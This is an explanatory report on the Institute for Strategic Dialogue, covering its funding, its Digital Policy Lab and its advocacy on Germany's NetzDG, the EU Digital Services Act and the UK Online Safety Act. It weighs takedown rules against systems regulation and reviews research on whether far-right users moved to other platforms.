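# The Institute for Strategic Dialogue on regulating online platforms: NetzDG, the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act

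## ISD and its Digital Policy Lab

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) is a London-based charity that studies extremism, online hate and disinformation, and advises governments on how to respond. It describes itself as a "think and do" tank. Besides publishing research, it trains local officials, runs a network of cities and monitors platforms for public authorities. Some of its advice concerns laws on online platforms in Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Since 2020 it has hosted the Digital Policy Lab, a working group for officials who write and enforce such laws.

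ISD says it has been working for about twenty years, slightly longer than the present charity has existed. The charity dates from 30 April 2008 and is a company limited by guarantee, according to ISD's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025). It has no shareholders, and each of its seven members promises to contribute up to £1 towards its debts if it closes. It has been on the charity register since April 2011, according to Open Charities' entry *Institute For Strategic Dialogue*. Stuart Fiertz chairs the trustees and Sasha Havlicek is chief executive. ISD has sister organisations in the United States, Germany, France and Jordan, and its page on donors, *Partnerships and Funders*, also lists one in Canada. ISD Germany is a non-profit limited company in Berlin.

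In 2024 the London charity had 42 employees and spent £6.0 million. Of that, £2.9 million went to research and digital analysis, £1.7 million to policy and advisory work, and £1.4 million to training and local projects. It published 36 reports and 92 shorter "Digital Dispatches" that year. Their subjects included the online rumours about the attacker's identity that spread after the Southport murders and before the riots that followed.

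### Who pays for it

The accounts cover the London charity and its French branch, so they leave out money that the other sister organisations raise and keep.

| Source of ISD's income, 2024 | Amount | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and multilateral bodies | £2.96m | 48% |
| Grants from ISD's US organisation | £1.13m | 19% |
| Trusts and foundations | £0.86m | 14% |
| Non-profit partners | £0.78m | 13% |
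| Companies | £0.24m | 4% |
| Individuals, subletting and interest | £0.16m | 3% |

Public money is ISD's largest source of income, though its share fell from 55% in 2023. The share is higher in policy and advisory work, the heading under which ISD reports on the Digital Policy Lab. Governments and multilateral bodies supplied 93% of project income under that heading in 2023 and 64% in 2024. The Charity Commission's *Financial history: Institute for Strategic Dialogue* lists £357,000 in government grants for 2023, against £3.1 million in ISD's accounts, probably because ISD's category is wider and includes foreign governments, the EU and UNESCO.

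The Packard Foundation awarded ISD's US organisation $750,000 in 2024 for general support over two years, according to the foundation's grant record, *Institute for Strategic Dialogue US*.

ISD also lists the institutions that have given any of its entities more than £1,000 or the local equivalent since January 2024, but does not give the amounts. Three of them are public bodies responsible for platform law. DG CNECT is the European Commission department that supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, the Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's regulator for the same Act, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for Britain's Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the British regulator, is not on the list. Microsoft and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, are on it, so some of the money comes from companies that these laws regulate.

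### Takedown rules and systems regulation

Three laws are central to ISD's work on platforms. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) set deadlines for large social networks to remove illegal content that users had reported. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became law in October 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024, requires online services to act on reports of illegal content and the largest services to assess and reduce wider risks to society. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 (OSA) requires services, under Ofcom's supervision, to protect users from illegal content and to protect children from some legal content too.

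The NetzDG was a takedown rule. Under such a rule, when a user reports a post that threatens a politician, the company must judge the post and, if it is illegal, remove it by a deadline. A regulator can check compliance case by case. But a company can meet every deadline while its recommender system, the software that selects and ranks what each user sees, shows the next threat to thousands of people before anyone complains.

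Systems regulation deals with how the service works. The regulator asks whether the company studied what its ranking promotes, whether it has moderators who read the language in question, and what it changed when it found a problem. One threatening post that stays online is not in itself a breach. The drawback is vagueness, because a regulator can count missed deadlines but has no similar way to tell whether a company has reduced risk enough.

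The DSA mixes the two. Users can report illegal posts, and national authorities can issue orders against them. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess "systemic risks" every year and act to reduce them. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

Republicans in the US Congress doubt that the distinction holds. The House Judiciary Committee's staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), begins with the DSA's requirement that platforms consider information "which is not illegal" when they assess risk. Platforms may respond by tightening their moderation rules. Since most companies have one set of rules for the whole world, the committee argues, a European duty to reduce the risk of disinformation leads to the removal of lawful American speech. Two successive EU commissioners, Thierry Breton and Henna Virkkunen, told the committee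 that the DSA does not regulate content or speech. The committee's Democratic members answered the report in *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, where they compare the DSA's removal duties with US law on copyright and child sexual abuse material. That comparison fits the removal duties but does not address the complaint about lawful speech.

The committee's own appendix contains some of the best evidence on this point. It reprints the discussion questions for a workshop that the Commission held with platforms in May 2025. Several are about systems, such as how a company might measure wrongful removals or find out whether minors use its reporting tools. Another is about how moderation could deal with memes and coded language that may spread hate. Removal is therefore one response among several, though probably the easiest for a company to show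 a regulator that can fine it. The two kinds of rule clearly differ in what the regulator has to prove, but their effects on speech differ less clearly.

### How the Lab works

Before it turned to platform law, ISD ran the Policy Planners Network on Countering Radicalisation and Extremism from 2008 to 2019, in which 12 governmental members exchanged information and guidance on counter-terrorism, extremism and hate. It started the Digital Policy Lab in 2020 with money from the German Federal Foreign Office. Later supporters include the Alfred Landecker Foundation, the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Public Safety Canada, a federal department, according to ISD's web page *Digital Policy Lab*.

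The page lists government agencies and regulators from 14 countries. Ten are European: the UK, Ireland, Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden and Slovakia. The other four are Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. The European Commission also belongs. The United States is not listed, although American officials took part in a working group and a summit in 2024.

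ISD calls the Lab "intergovernmental", which could mislead. ISD is a charity, and it invites the members itself. No treaty created the Lab, it has no legal powers, and its meetings don't oblige members to do anything.

Most of the Lab's activity takes place online. Officials meet regularly to discuss a theme such as researchers' access to data or the design of algorithms. Before each session, ISD circulates and publishes a Policy Digest, which describes policy but makes no recommendations. The sixth, ISD's *Digital Policy Lab* digest (2022), gives an overview of new regulatory and voluntary measures in member countries. Working groups study one subject in more depth and produce a policy brief. One met in July 2024 to discuss private messaging, with members from the European Commission, the Netherlands, Slovakia, the UK and the US, and produced ISD's *Online Safety Regulation & Private Online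 Communications* (2025). In 2025 a group worked with the British Foreign Office on resilience to online misogyny, and in 2026 another worked with Public Safety Canada on trends in youth radicalisation. Both partners were also among the Lab's funders.

ISD held an in-person summit in September 2023 with officials from North America, Europe and the Pacific, including Australia's eSafety Commissioner (ISD, 2023). In October 2024, 65 officials, regulators and experts met at the Canadian embassy in Berlin to discuss the DSA, the OSA, data access and the effect of AI on online safety. The French embassy in Berlin hosted the summit of 2–3 July 2025. ISD says the summits' agenda has moved from the foundations of digital governance to enforcement, and then to keeping regulation resilient "amid geopolitical change".

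The Lab's first cycle of discussions among officials ran from September 2020 to January 2021, according to the publication page, *Digital Policy Lab '20* (2021). ISD published five papers from these sessions on 13 April 2021. One summarises the DSA and the British Online Safety Bill, neither of which was yet law. Three are discussion papers, on transparency, on national and international models of regulation, and on future questions. The fifth, which ISD labels a "provocation paper", sets out five models for a liberal democratic internet.

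In their transparency paper in *Digital Policy Lab '20 Companion Papers*, Colliver, Comerford and colleagues (2021) cover the main issues from a two-day event in November 2020 and include participants' contributions. They argue that a government cannot tell which remedy would be effective and proportionate until it knows how large a problem is. Companies' own reports do not show this, because a company can report only the activity it has detected. The paper cites work before the 2019 European Parliament elections, when ISD and partner organisations found nineteen networks of deceptive accounts on Facebook and Twitter while looking at just six EU countries. Outsiders can therefore find what a company has missed or not yet disclosed, but Colliver and colleagues complain that they cannot tell how much remains.

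Their proposed remedy came from a transparency framework that ISD had published in 2019, before the Lab existed. The paper is therefore partly a record of officials' discussion and partly a restatement of ISD's own programme, and a reader cannot always tell the two apart. According to a notice at the front, the views are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect those of participants or funders, so a government's attendance does not mean that it endorsed any proposal.

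### Shared evidence and privileged access

The argument for such a forum is that a handful of companies serve all these countries, mostly under one set of rules, while each regulator sees complaints and data from its own market. If one regulator works out how to test a recommender system, the others can save months by copying the method, and small regulators gain most. EU regulators already meet in the European Board for Digital Services. Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea are outside the EU's institutions, but a charity can invite their regulators too without negotiating a treaty.

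*Transparency Recommendations for Regulatory Regimes of Digital Platforms*, a paper from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), similarly suggests that non-governmental organisations could provide a venue for cooperation among digital regulators, and gives ISD's Lab as an example. CIGI makes this suggestion as the organiser of a comparable network.

One objection is that ISD's combined roles, each ordinary for a research charity, give it a standing with regulators that a group with opposite views, or a small platform, would find hard to match. ISD campaigns for particular rules. Through the Lab it also chooses the themes, invites the experts and writes the papers for officials who decide on those rules or apply them, and some of their governments pay ISD. Outside the Lab, the German justice ministry funded ISD's studies of the NetzDG, and in April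 2024 ISD began to monitor, as part of a consortium, whether Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok comply with the DSA. It sends DG CNECT monthly reports on this work, which covers eight languages.

Descriptions of the lab's other participants differ. The Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Digital Policy Lab*, a funder's account, mentions experts from industry, universities and civil society. ISD's page mentions only those from universities and civil society.

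ISD generally answers doubts about its independence by citing its funding policy. It states that its contracts with donors ensure that funding "in no way influences the findings" of its research, that it may refuse or return money, and that having a wide range of donors protects it. The last point has some force, because although nearly half of ISD's income comes from public bodies, no single government supplies all of that half. But the policy covers only funders' influence over ISD, and the main objection to the Lab concerns ISD's influence over officials.

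Criticism from Washington has been loud, but little of it is about ISD in particular. In its July 2025 report, the House Judiciary Committee accuses civil society groups at the Commission's May workshop of arguing "uniformly" for more censorship. ISD's name appears only in an appendix, in an email that an employee of an unnamed platform wrote from memory some two months after the workshop. The employee places ISD on the disinformation panel and calls it "quite aggressive and critical against platforms not working with fact checkers". That complaint concerns a dispute about fact-checking. The demand in the same email for the removal of everything hateful and harmful came from another group, Access Now. The email does confirm that ISD argues its case in front of regulators, on this occasion with platforms present to respond.

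The House Judiciary Committee returned to the subject in February 2026 with *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*, which attacks "censorious civil society organizations" as a class for joining platforms and Commission officials in more than 90 meetings on the EU's disinformation code. One of those it names is the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, whose *US pressure on the Digital Services Act in the Netherlands* (2026) also recounts that the US government imposed visa bans in December 2025 on Breton and four NGO staff members over their involvement in the DSA. These events are relevant to the conditions in which ISD works, but they are not evidence about its conduct. In the accounts they approved in September 2025, ISD's trustees list a "hostile or politicised" environment and bad-faith lawsuits among the charity's key risks, and report that they have retained lawyers.

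### Whether the Lab has changed any rule

The access objection would be stronger if there were a known rule that the Lab had produced. ISD says that the network "supports the development of policy approaches", but on its page about the Lab it does not credit the group with any particular clause or regulatory decision.

The Lab can hardly have originated the DSA's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission opened its consultation on the DSA in June 2020, three months before the Lab's first session, and the proposal it published that December already contained the duty. The Lab could have affected later stages, such as the amendments of 2021 and 2022, the British bill, or the way regulators now enforce both laws. To establish that, someone would have to trace a specific amendment or piece of guidance back to a session, through a draft or an official's testimony. ISD has documented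 only attendance, topics and publications, which show that officials find the meetings worth their time.

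## Removing posts or regulating systems: NetzDG and the Digital Services Act

ISD has looked most closely at the choice between takedown rules and systems regulation in Germany. Germany's NetzDG was one of the strictest takedown laws in any democracy until the DSA displaced it. The ministry that drafted NetzDG paid ISD to study how the far right behaved under the law.

### How NetzDG worked

NetzDG applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. It covered about twenty existing speech offences, including incitement to hatred, threats and insult, and created no new ones. Each network had to offer an accessible channel for complaints about such offences. After receiving a complaint, the network had 24 hours to remove or block "manifestly unlawful" content and normally seven days to decide harder cases.

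Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months. The Federal Office of Justice could fine a company up to €50 million, but only for failures in its procedures, not for a single wrong decision about a post. The takedown rule therefore also regulated a kind of system, the company's process for handling complaints, but it did not regulate how posts were ranked.

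The office imposed its first fine, €2 million, on Facebook in July 2019 for incomplete reporting. Facebook had counted 1,704 reported items in the first half of 2018, while Twitter and YouTube each counted more than 200,000. The office objected that Facebook had counted only complaints made through a separate NetzDG form and left out those made through its ordinary flagging button. The fine shows how heavily the regulator relied on companies' own counts, but it is not evidence that hate fell or moved elsewhere. ISD's 2021 transparency paper also criticised this reliance on companies' counts.

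Amendments in 2021 made the complaint channel easier to use, gave both the complainant and the author of a post the right to have a decision reviewed, and let researchers request data. They also required networks to pass some serious posts to the federal police. Google and Meta challenged the new duties in court, and the Cologne administrative court overturned one provision for breaching EU law, as the regional media regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2023) noted.

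EU law then displaced what remained of NetzDG. In April 2023 the Federal Office of Justice opened fine proceedings against Twitter. The case concerned defamatory tweets about one person that appeared over four months and that users had reported. That November the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state may not impose "general and abstract" obligations on online services established in another member state. Most large platforms have their European base in Ireland. *The German Far Right Online*, ISD's longitudinal study, reports that the justice ministry confirmed the office would drop the case (Matlach and Hammer, 2024). Germany repealed most of NetzDG in May 2024.

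### The DSA's yearly cycle

The DSA keeps a complaint channel. Under Article 16, anyone can report illegal content to a hosting service, which must act quickly but has no deadline in hours. Reports from "trusted flaggers", expert bodies that national regulators have approved, take priority.

Very large platforms then have a second set of duties, which Rolfe (2024), in *EU Digital Services Act*, describes in an explainer for ISD. The cycle has four steps:

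1. **Assessment (Article 34).** At least once a year the company examines how its service could contribute to four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to health, children, wellbeing or victims of gender-based violence. It must look at ranking, moderation, advertising, its terms and its use of data, and weigh how severe and how probable each risk is.
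2. **Mitigation (Article 35).** The company chooses measures that fit the risks it has found, such as testing and changing its recommender system.
3. **Audit (Article 37).** An independent auditor, whom the company pays, checks compliance every year.
4. **Supervision.** The Commission can demand information, open proceedings, order interim measures and impose the Act's fines.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act can change a product before any fine is imposed. TikTok suspended TikTok Lite's rewards for time spent on the app in the EU after the Commission announced an investigation and threatened interim measures. A takedown rule could not have applied to that feature, because the problem was not in any particular post.

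### One post under both laws

Suppose a Facebook user in Saxony writes that residents should take clubs and drive the refugees out of the local hostel. The post quickly gets many reactions, so the recommender system shows it to 200,000 people overnight.

Under NetzDG, Facebook has no duty to act on a post until somebody complains about it. If someone reports a post and a moderator judges it to be manifest incitement, Facebook must remove it within 24 hours of the complaint. Facebook would then have complied in full, even if 200,000 people had already seen the post and copies stayed up because nobody had reported them.

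Under the DSA, the neighbour complains in the same way and Facebook must still remove the post, perhaps more slowly. It must also give the author reasons and a chance to appeal. The Commission later asks whether Facebook's last risk assessment examined if its ranking rewards posts like this one. If the ranking does, the Commission also asks whether Facebook gave less weight to angry comments, slowed the spread of posts that nobody has reviewed, or hired more German-speaking moderators. To show a breach, the Commission would need evidence of a pattern across many posts.

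If the user instead wrote only that refugees do not belong in the town, the post would be hostile but probably lawful. NetzDG did not require Facebook to act on such posts. The DSA does not require their removal either, but Facebook may have to consider how its system spreads them when it assesses risks to fundamental rights or civic discourse. Much of the disagreement between ISD and free-expression critics is about posts of this kind.

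### Faster removal, better design or fewer rules

The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against extremist material online, wanted NetzDG tightened. On this view, a threat can do most of its damage within hours, parliament has already defined what is illegal, and a company with a fixed deadline has to employ enough people to meet it. When the organisation reported clearly illegal videos to YouTube in early 2020, YouTube blocked only about a third of them. The proposed remedy is regular compliance testing and automatic detection of material that moderators have already found illegal. To those who hold this view, a law without a deadline in hours looks like a step backwards.

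Justitia, a Danish think tank, found in *Rushing to Judgment* (2021) that courts in several European countries took more than two years on average to reach a first ruling in hate-speech cases. Under NetzDG's deadlines, a moderator had to decide within a day or a week. The law penalised companies for failing to remove illegal posts but not for deleting lawful ones, so a cautious company had reason to delete. Systems regulation can also limit lawful speech, because a change to ranking can cut its audience without any court having considered it.

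It is hard to establish how many lawful posts were removed because of NetzDG. In the first half of 2018, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube removed between 11% and 27% of the items reported to them under the law, so they were not simply deleting on request. But those figures don't measure how many of the removed posts were lawful. The Future of Free Speech, a project that Justitia founded, reported in 2024 that more than 98% of the deleted comments it examined on German Facebook pages and YouTube channels were legal. That figure does not measure the law's effect either, because page owners and commenters also delete comments.

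ISD preferred systems regulation but did not oppose NetzDG. In *The Online Ecosystem of the German Far-Right*, Guhl, Ebner and Rau (2020) placed Germany "at the forefront" of legislation on illegal hate speech and credited the law with forcing large companies to make greater efforts. They faulted its "narrow focus on content moderation and removal", which left the design of platforms untouched, and saw a risk that the law would drive extremists to services outside its scope. They wanted a duty of care "alongside" it, which would legally require platforms to protect users from foreseeable harm, in proportion to each platform's size. The paper carries a notice that ISD does not generally take positions on policy and that the views are the authors' own. Four years later, Matlach and Hammer still thought it necessary to enforce moderation on large platforms, and wanted the Commission to draw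 on the Federal Office of Justice's experience. Neither paper's recommendations take a position on the 24-hour deadline or the size of the fines.

The best argument for ISD's approach comes from its own research. In a sample of almost 1,000 posts from alternative platforms, Guhl and colleagues identified seven that advocated violence or supported terrorist groups. Most of the rest were probably legal in Germany. Faster removal would leave nearly all of the posts in place, whereas changing recommendations could limit how far they spread. This approach requires transparency first, because regulators and researchers cannot judge a ranking system without data about what it promotes.

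Critics can also use this finding. Guhl and colleagues suggest "not prioritising legal far-right content" in recommendations as an example of what a duty of care might achieve. Their definition of the far right includes the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party with seats in the German parliament. Such a rule would treat lawful political speech differently according to its viewpoint, even if it were called design regulation. A rule that limited the pull of all provocative content would be easier to defend. Guhl and colleagues recognise part of the danger, warning that banning accounts could also shrink the audience for "entirely legitimate political positions".

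### Whether hate fell or moved

The case for takedown rules would be much weaker if NetzDG merely pushed extremists onto Telegram. ISD has published three studies relevant to this question, but none compares behaviour before and after the law.

For the 2020 study, funded by the Robert Bosch Foundation, Guhl and colleagues found 379 far-right and right-wing populist channels on ten alternative platforms. They estimated that between 15,000 and 50,000 German speakers with far-right beliefs used these platforms. For 25 influencers and groups, they compared each one's largest following on an alternative platform with its largest following, current or former, on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube. The alternative audiences were 11.3% the size of the mainstream ones. The figure was 8.9% for the five that had lost their main account and 12.7% for the 14 that had lost none. They concluded provisionally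 that bans reduce reach and do not send followers elsewhere in large numbers.

The contrast between banned and unbanned accounts is weaker than it looks because one of the five that lost accounts had 256,000 mainstream followers, more than twice as many as the other four combined. Excluding it from the study's table raises the figure for the other four to about 16%, higher than for those that kept all their accounts. That is still a small fraction, so the finding of lost reach holds. But platforms often banned these accounts under their own rules, so the study does not show that NetzDG caused displacement or that hate decreased.

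The German justice ministry funded the other two. For *Escape Routes* (2022), Hammer, Matlach and colleagues started from a list of far-right and related accounts and collected 253,814 posts from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube between January and mid-May 2021. About half of the roughly 100,000 links in these posts led to established platforms, usually the one on which the link appeared. Telegram was by far the most popular alternative, with 2,951 posts linking to it, compared with 242 for the next, the streaming service DLive. The report's subtitle describes users as circumventing NetzDG, but the data show people promoting their presence on other platforms while staying on the established ones, which is compatible with both circumvention and ordinary self-promotion. The study did not measure whether NetzDG reduced hate or caused users to move.

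Matlach and Hammer followed the same milieu for longer. They analysed 1.27 million Telegram messages from 225 channels, the activity of about 1,000 accounts on five platforms, and the links in 4.2 million messages from 849 accounts. Far-right accounts gained followers on the large platforms in 2021 and 2022. Links to smaller platforms usually made up 6% to 9% of links to social media. That share peaked at 12.3% in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and platforms began to enforce EU sanctions on Russian state media, and had fallen to 6.5% by December.

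Gettr, a rival to Twitter with a largely conservative and far-right audience, offers the clearest hint that moderation affects where people go. Its share of the links to smaller platforms fell from 57% to 32% between October and December 2022, as Twitter relaxed its moderation under Elon Musk. But three accounts had posted almost half of all Gettr links, so a few people's habits could account for much of the fall. The project found that far-right users kept using the large platforms, although it had begun with the assumption that NetzDG would make them leave. Its data start more than three years after the law came into force, so they can't show whether users had left earlier or whether the law reduced hate.

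Some users did move between platforms. *Zur Bedeutung von Dark Social & Deplatforming*, a separate longitudinal analysis of 259 German-speaking far-right channels and groups on Telegram, records activists urging followers to switch there after bans elsewhere. This is evidence of displacement after platforms' decisions, but not of displacement caused by NetzDG.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, by the economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, is the only study here designed to isolate the effect of NetzDG. It compares places and users more and less exposed to far-right social media, before and after the law. Posts became less hateful, and use of the moderated platforms rose. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use, a measure of how much such use typically varies between towns. The effect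 is modest, and the estimate assumes that these towns would have followed similar trends without the law.

It is compatible with ISD's findings. A law can make the average post milder while a committed core of users stays and adapts. Hammer and colleagues describe far-right users posting milder or coded messages on large platforms and blunter ones elsewhere. Coded language could also make online hate look rarer than it is, though it could not cause a fall in recorded crimes. However, Matlach and Hammer cite interviews in which civil society organisations said they saw little effect on the prevalence or visibility of hate speech.

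Smaller platforms remain a problem under both laws, and ISD's view of them has shifted. In 2020 Guhl and colleagues thought that extending NetzDG to them would often be unworkable because they lacked the staff. By 2024 Matlach and Hammer wanted them "effectively regulated alongside" the large ones. They also asked the Commission to check whether Telegram, which then reported about 33 million EU users, really fell below the DSA's threshold of 45 million. Rolfe makes no proposal but reports the criticism that the DSA does too little about small, high-risk services, which British law can treat more strictly. Lowering a size threshold would cover more of these services but would also burden many harmless ones.

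### Who decides what is systemic

Griffin (2025) points out in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* that the DSA does not define "systemic risk", and that its four categories of such risk are so broad that they could cover a huge range of policy issues. A company can therefore define its duties narrowly and then report that it has met them. The Commission could also press companies to restrict lawful speech that no legislature has described.

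ISD Germany's fullest reply is a research agenda by Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA*. They concede that companies' first published assessments tended to concentrate on symptoms, such as the amount of illegal content, and largely neglected design. They also acknowledge that some scholars fear vague duties undermine the principle that only law may restrict speech. But they defend the open definition of systemic risk because harms on platforms build up gradually and keep changing, whereas financial regulators know how one bank's failure spreads to others and can write rules for it. The meaning of the term is supposed to develop through assessments, oversight and outside research.

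To give that process some structure, they divide severity and likelihood, the two things the DSA tells companies to weigh, into six dimensions. Applied to the post about the hostel, they would lead to questions like these:

| Dimension | What an investigator might ask |
|---|---|
| Severity: scale | How much further do such posts travel than in a chronological feed? |
| Severity: scope | Which groups, regions and languages do they affect? |
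| Severity: remediability | How long does removal take, and does lower ranking reduce the spread? |
| Likelihood: platform characteristics | Does the ranking reward angry reactions? |
| Likelihood: historical patterns | Has this happened before, and did earlier fixes work? |
| Likelihood: contextual factors | Is there an election or a crisis? |

This would make it harder for a company to pass off a count of deleted posts as a risk assessment. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for when a risk becomes systemic, leaving that to regulators and, in disputes, the courts.

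The paper's test case, whether platforms amplify some political content more than other content, shows that an answer may be a long way off. One study found that Twitter favoured the mainstream right in six of seven countries. Research on YouTube found a tilt to the left in one period and towards far-right content in another. The paper concludes that the evidence falls short of establishing a systemic risk, because outsiders can hardly separate the effect of the algorithm from what politicians post and what users want to see. Better data would help with that, but it would not decide what kind of public debate a society ought to have, which the paper accepts is a question of values.

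AlgorithmWatch's *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks ensures flexibility and transparency* (2025) also defends leaving room for judgement, arguing that if regulators demanded one method, companies might optimise for the metric instead of good outcomes. This is a sound reason to avoid a single score, but it does little to justify secrecy. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues want companies and regulators to disclose the metrics and benchmarks behind risk assessments. While these remain confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has chosen benchmarks that are easy to meet.

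Some common ground is forming on systemic risks. The European Board for Digital Services must publish a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent recurring risks and good practice in reducing them. AlgorithmWatch contributed to the first report at their invitation, according to Marsh (2025) in *Risks come not just from technology*, and the Board and the Commission promised in it to engage more with outside researchers in 2026. These reports can help regulators compare companies, but they are not rulings on whether any company has complied. The courts have also begun to narrow the term "systemic risks". In Amazon's 2025 case against the Commission, the judges took it to mean large-scale risks to society and rejected the analogy with finance, according to a summary on the page of DSA Observatory's *Two Stories of DSA Data (Non)-Access from an NGO perspective*.

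In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission could prove all three breaches without first establishing what a systemic risk is. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* lists the decision among the Commission's actions on transparency for research.

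## ISD's demands on the UK Online Safety Act

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact explains on its page *Our policy calls* that the UK's Online Safety Act is mainly systems regulation. ISD argued for such a law in 2019. Since then it has complained that outsiders have too little chance to check what companies report, and that Ofcom's rules are poorly suited to small, dangerous services.

### How the Act works

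The Act applies to search engines and to services where users see each other's content. According to *Online Safety Regulation* (2026), a guide by the law firm White & Case, each company must identify, assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and, if children can use its service, from content harmful to them. Ofcom writes codes of practice that set out how to meet these duties. A company that follows the codes counts as compliant. It can choose other measures, but must explain how they meet the duties.

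The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Since 25 July 2025, services have also had to use age checks to keep children away from pornography and from harmful material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, Computer Weekly reports. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute's *UK Online Safety Act* describes a rollout still under way in the first half of 2026, with platforms complying at different speeds.

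A service's size affects its duties in two ways. Ofcom's codes set more requirements for "large" services, those with more than 7 million monthly UK users. The Act also places some services in categories with extra duties, such as yearly transparency reports, and Category 1 carries the most. A 2023 Lords amendment allowed smaller platforms to be placed in Category 1 because of the risks their functions create, according to the Local Government Association's *Online Safety Bill, Third Reading, House of Lords* (2023). Ministers did not use this option in their 2025 regulations, which place a service with a recommender system in Category 1 if it has more than 34 million UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share content.

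### Content that is legal but harmful to adults

The draft bill of May 2021 went further than the Act. Clause 11 required the largest services to state in their terms how they would deal with content that was legal but harmful to adults, and to apply those terms consistently. It did not require any service to remove such content, although some press coverage, including The Independent's *Government accused of ‘weakening’ Online Safety Bill*, reported that the measures would have forced sites to take material down.

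The government dropped these duties in November 2022 and replaced them with a "triple shield", which includes giving adults more control over what they see, as JURIST's *UK government removes ban on ‘legal but harmful’ content* (2022) reported. The largest services must also enforce their own terms of service. The Open Rights Group's *Changes to Online Safety Bill embed power of tech companies* objected to this requirement too, because companies can still ban whatever lawful speech they like and the state now makes them enforce those bans.

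ISD appears to have published no position on the 2022 change. Its closest statement is from three years earlier, in its response to the government's Online Harms White Paper. ISD (2019) wanted rules on content moderation to cover only illegal harms. For legal harms such as disinformation, it wanted transparency and safer design, and warned that moderation rules for these harms "would endanger rights to free speech". It is unclear from this what ISD thought of clause 11, which combined a risk assessment with rules on how companies treat content.

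A coalition of campaign groups did defend the clause in Hope not Hate's *Free Speech For All* (2021), arguing that the law should treat legal but harmful content as a design problem and that abuse already silences many of the people it targets. The report cites ISD's research on vaccine disinformation but does not name ISD among its contributors.

### What ISD asked for in 2019

ISD developed its White Paper response with the think tank Demos, the foundation Luminate and the campaign group Digital Action. The response's main principle was safety by design, under which companies should look for ways a product could cause harm as they build it and stress-test it before release, so that moderators are not the only protection.

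For private messaging, ISD gave the example of WhatsApp's decision to let users forward a message only five times. Such a limit slows a rumour without anyone reading private messages. ISD thought one-to-one messages should stay outside the regulator's remit, and closed groups should count as private until somebody showed otherwise.

ISD also wanted a regulator with technical staff and strong powers to inspect algorithms. Inspectors would interview engineers, examine training data, review source code and run controlled experiments to test whether an algorithm caused harm, much as regulators test medicines and food. If a company refused and there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the regulator could seek a warrant. Inspections would normally take place on the company's own systems to protect trade secrets and personal data.

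Much of what ISD asked for is now law. Ofcom can demand information about algorithms, remotely watch a company's systems operate and require the company to run tests. Other groups were asking too, so it would be wrong to credit the result to ISD. Demos, for instance, told the committee examining the draft bill that it relied too heavily on platforms' own assessments. ISD also objected to the Home Secretary having direct control over some of the codes, but the Act still lets the responsible minister direct Ofcom to change a draft code on grounds such as national security or public safety.

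### What ISD wanted from Ofcom

ISD's *Ofcom Consultation* (2024) is a more detailed response to Ofcom's first draft codes on illegal content. Its heading is dated February 2023, but February 2024 is more likely because the text discusses the Act as law, and the Act became law only in October 2023.

ISD feared that the codes would write existing industry practice into regulation. It argued that they relied too much on user reports and moderation, and often exempted smaller services from testing features in advance. It wanted companies to test recommender systems before launch and before every change, and said small companies that lacked the means to do so should consider whether to run an untested recommender at all. 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), a joint civil-society briefing on the finished codes, makes a similar criticism, citing a "low baseline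 for compliance".

ISD proposed either setting the threshold for a large service at one to two million users or adding a medium tier. It argued that Telegram and Discord probably have millions of British users and matter a great deal to extremist networks. ISD had also become more worried about closed groups. Telegram's private groups can hold up to 200,000 members, and ISD warned that companies could label much of their service "private" to avoid their duties. It asked Ofcom to make each company set and justify a reasonable limit. ISD had suggested the same tests in 2019, including group size and how members join, but its emphasis had moved from protecting privacy to closing a loophole.

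The third submission came after the Southport riots. ISD (2025) gave written evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee for its inquiry into misinformation and algorithms, published in January 2025. Together the two later documents contain five main demands besides data access:

| ISD's demand | The Act and Ofcom's codes |
|---|---|
| Mandatory audits by independent third parties, above all for the riskiest services | No routine outside audit. Ofcom can order an expert report or carry out an audit itself. |
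| Duties for small services that reflect risk and functions as well as size | The illegal-content duties apply at every size, and some code measures depend on risk. The "large" threshold and the 2025 category thresholds rely on user numbers. |
| An explicit duty to have a crisis protocol, with human-rights safeguards | None in the Act. Ofcom proposed adding crisis measures to its codes in June 2025. |
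| Common measures that allow comparison between companies | Only categorised services must publish yearly transparency reports. Ofcom specifies the contents. |
| Labels on AI-generated content, especially political content | No general labelling duty. |

Ofcom has taken some action on small services that the table does not show. ISD had urged it to take "swift, precedent-setting action" against uncooperative ones, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. The size of the fine, and 4chan's decision to fight Ofcom in an American court, suggest that a lower user threshold would not by itself make such services comply.

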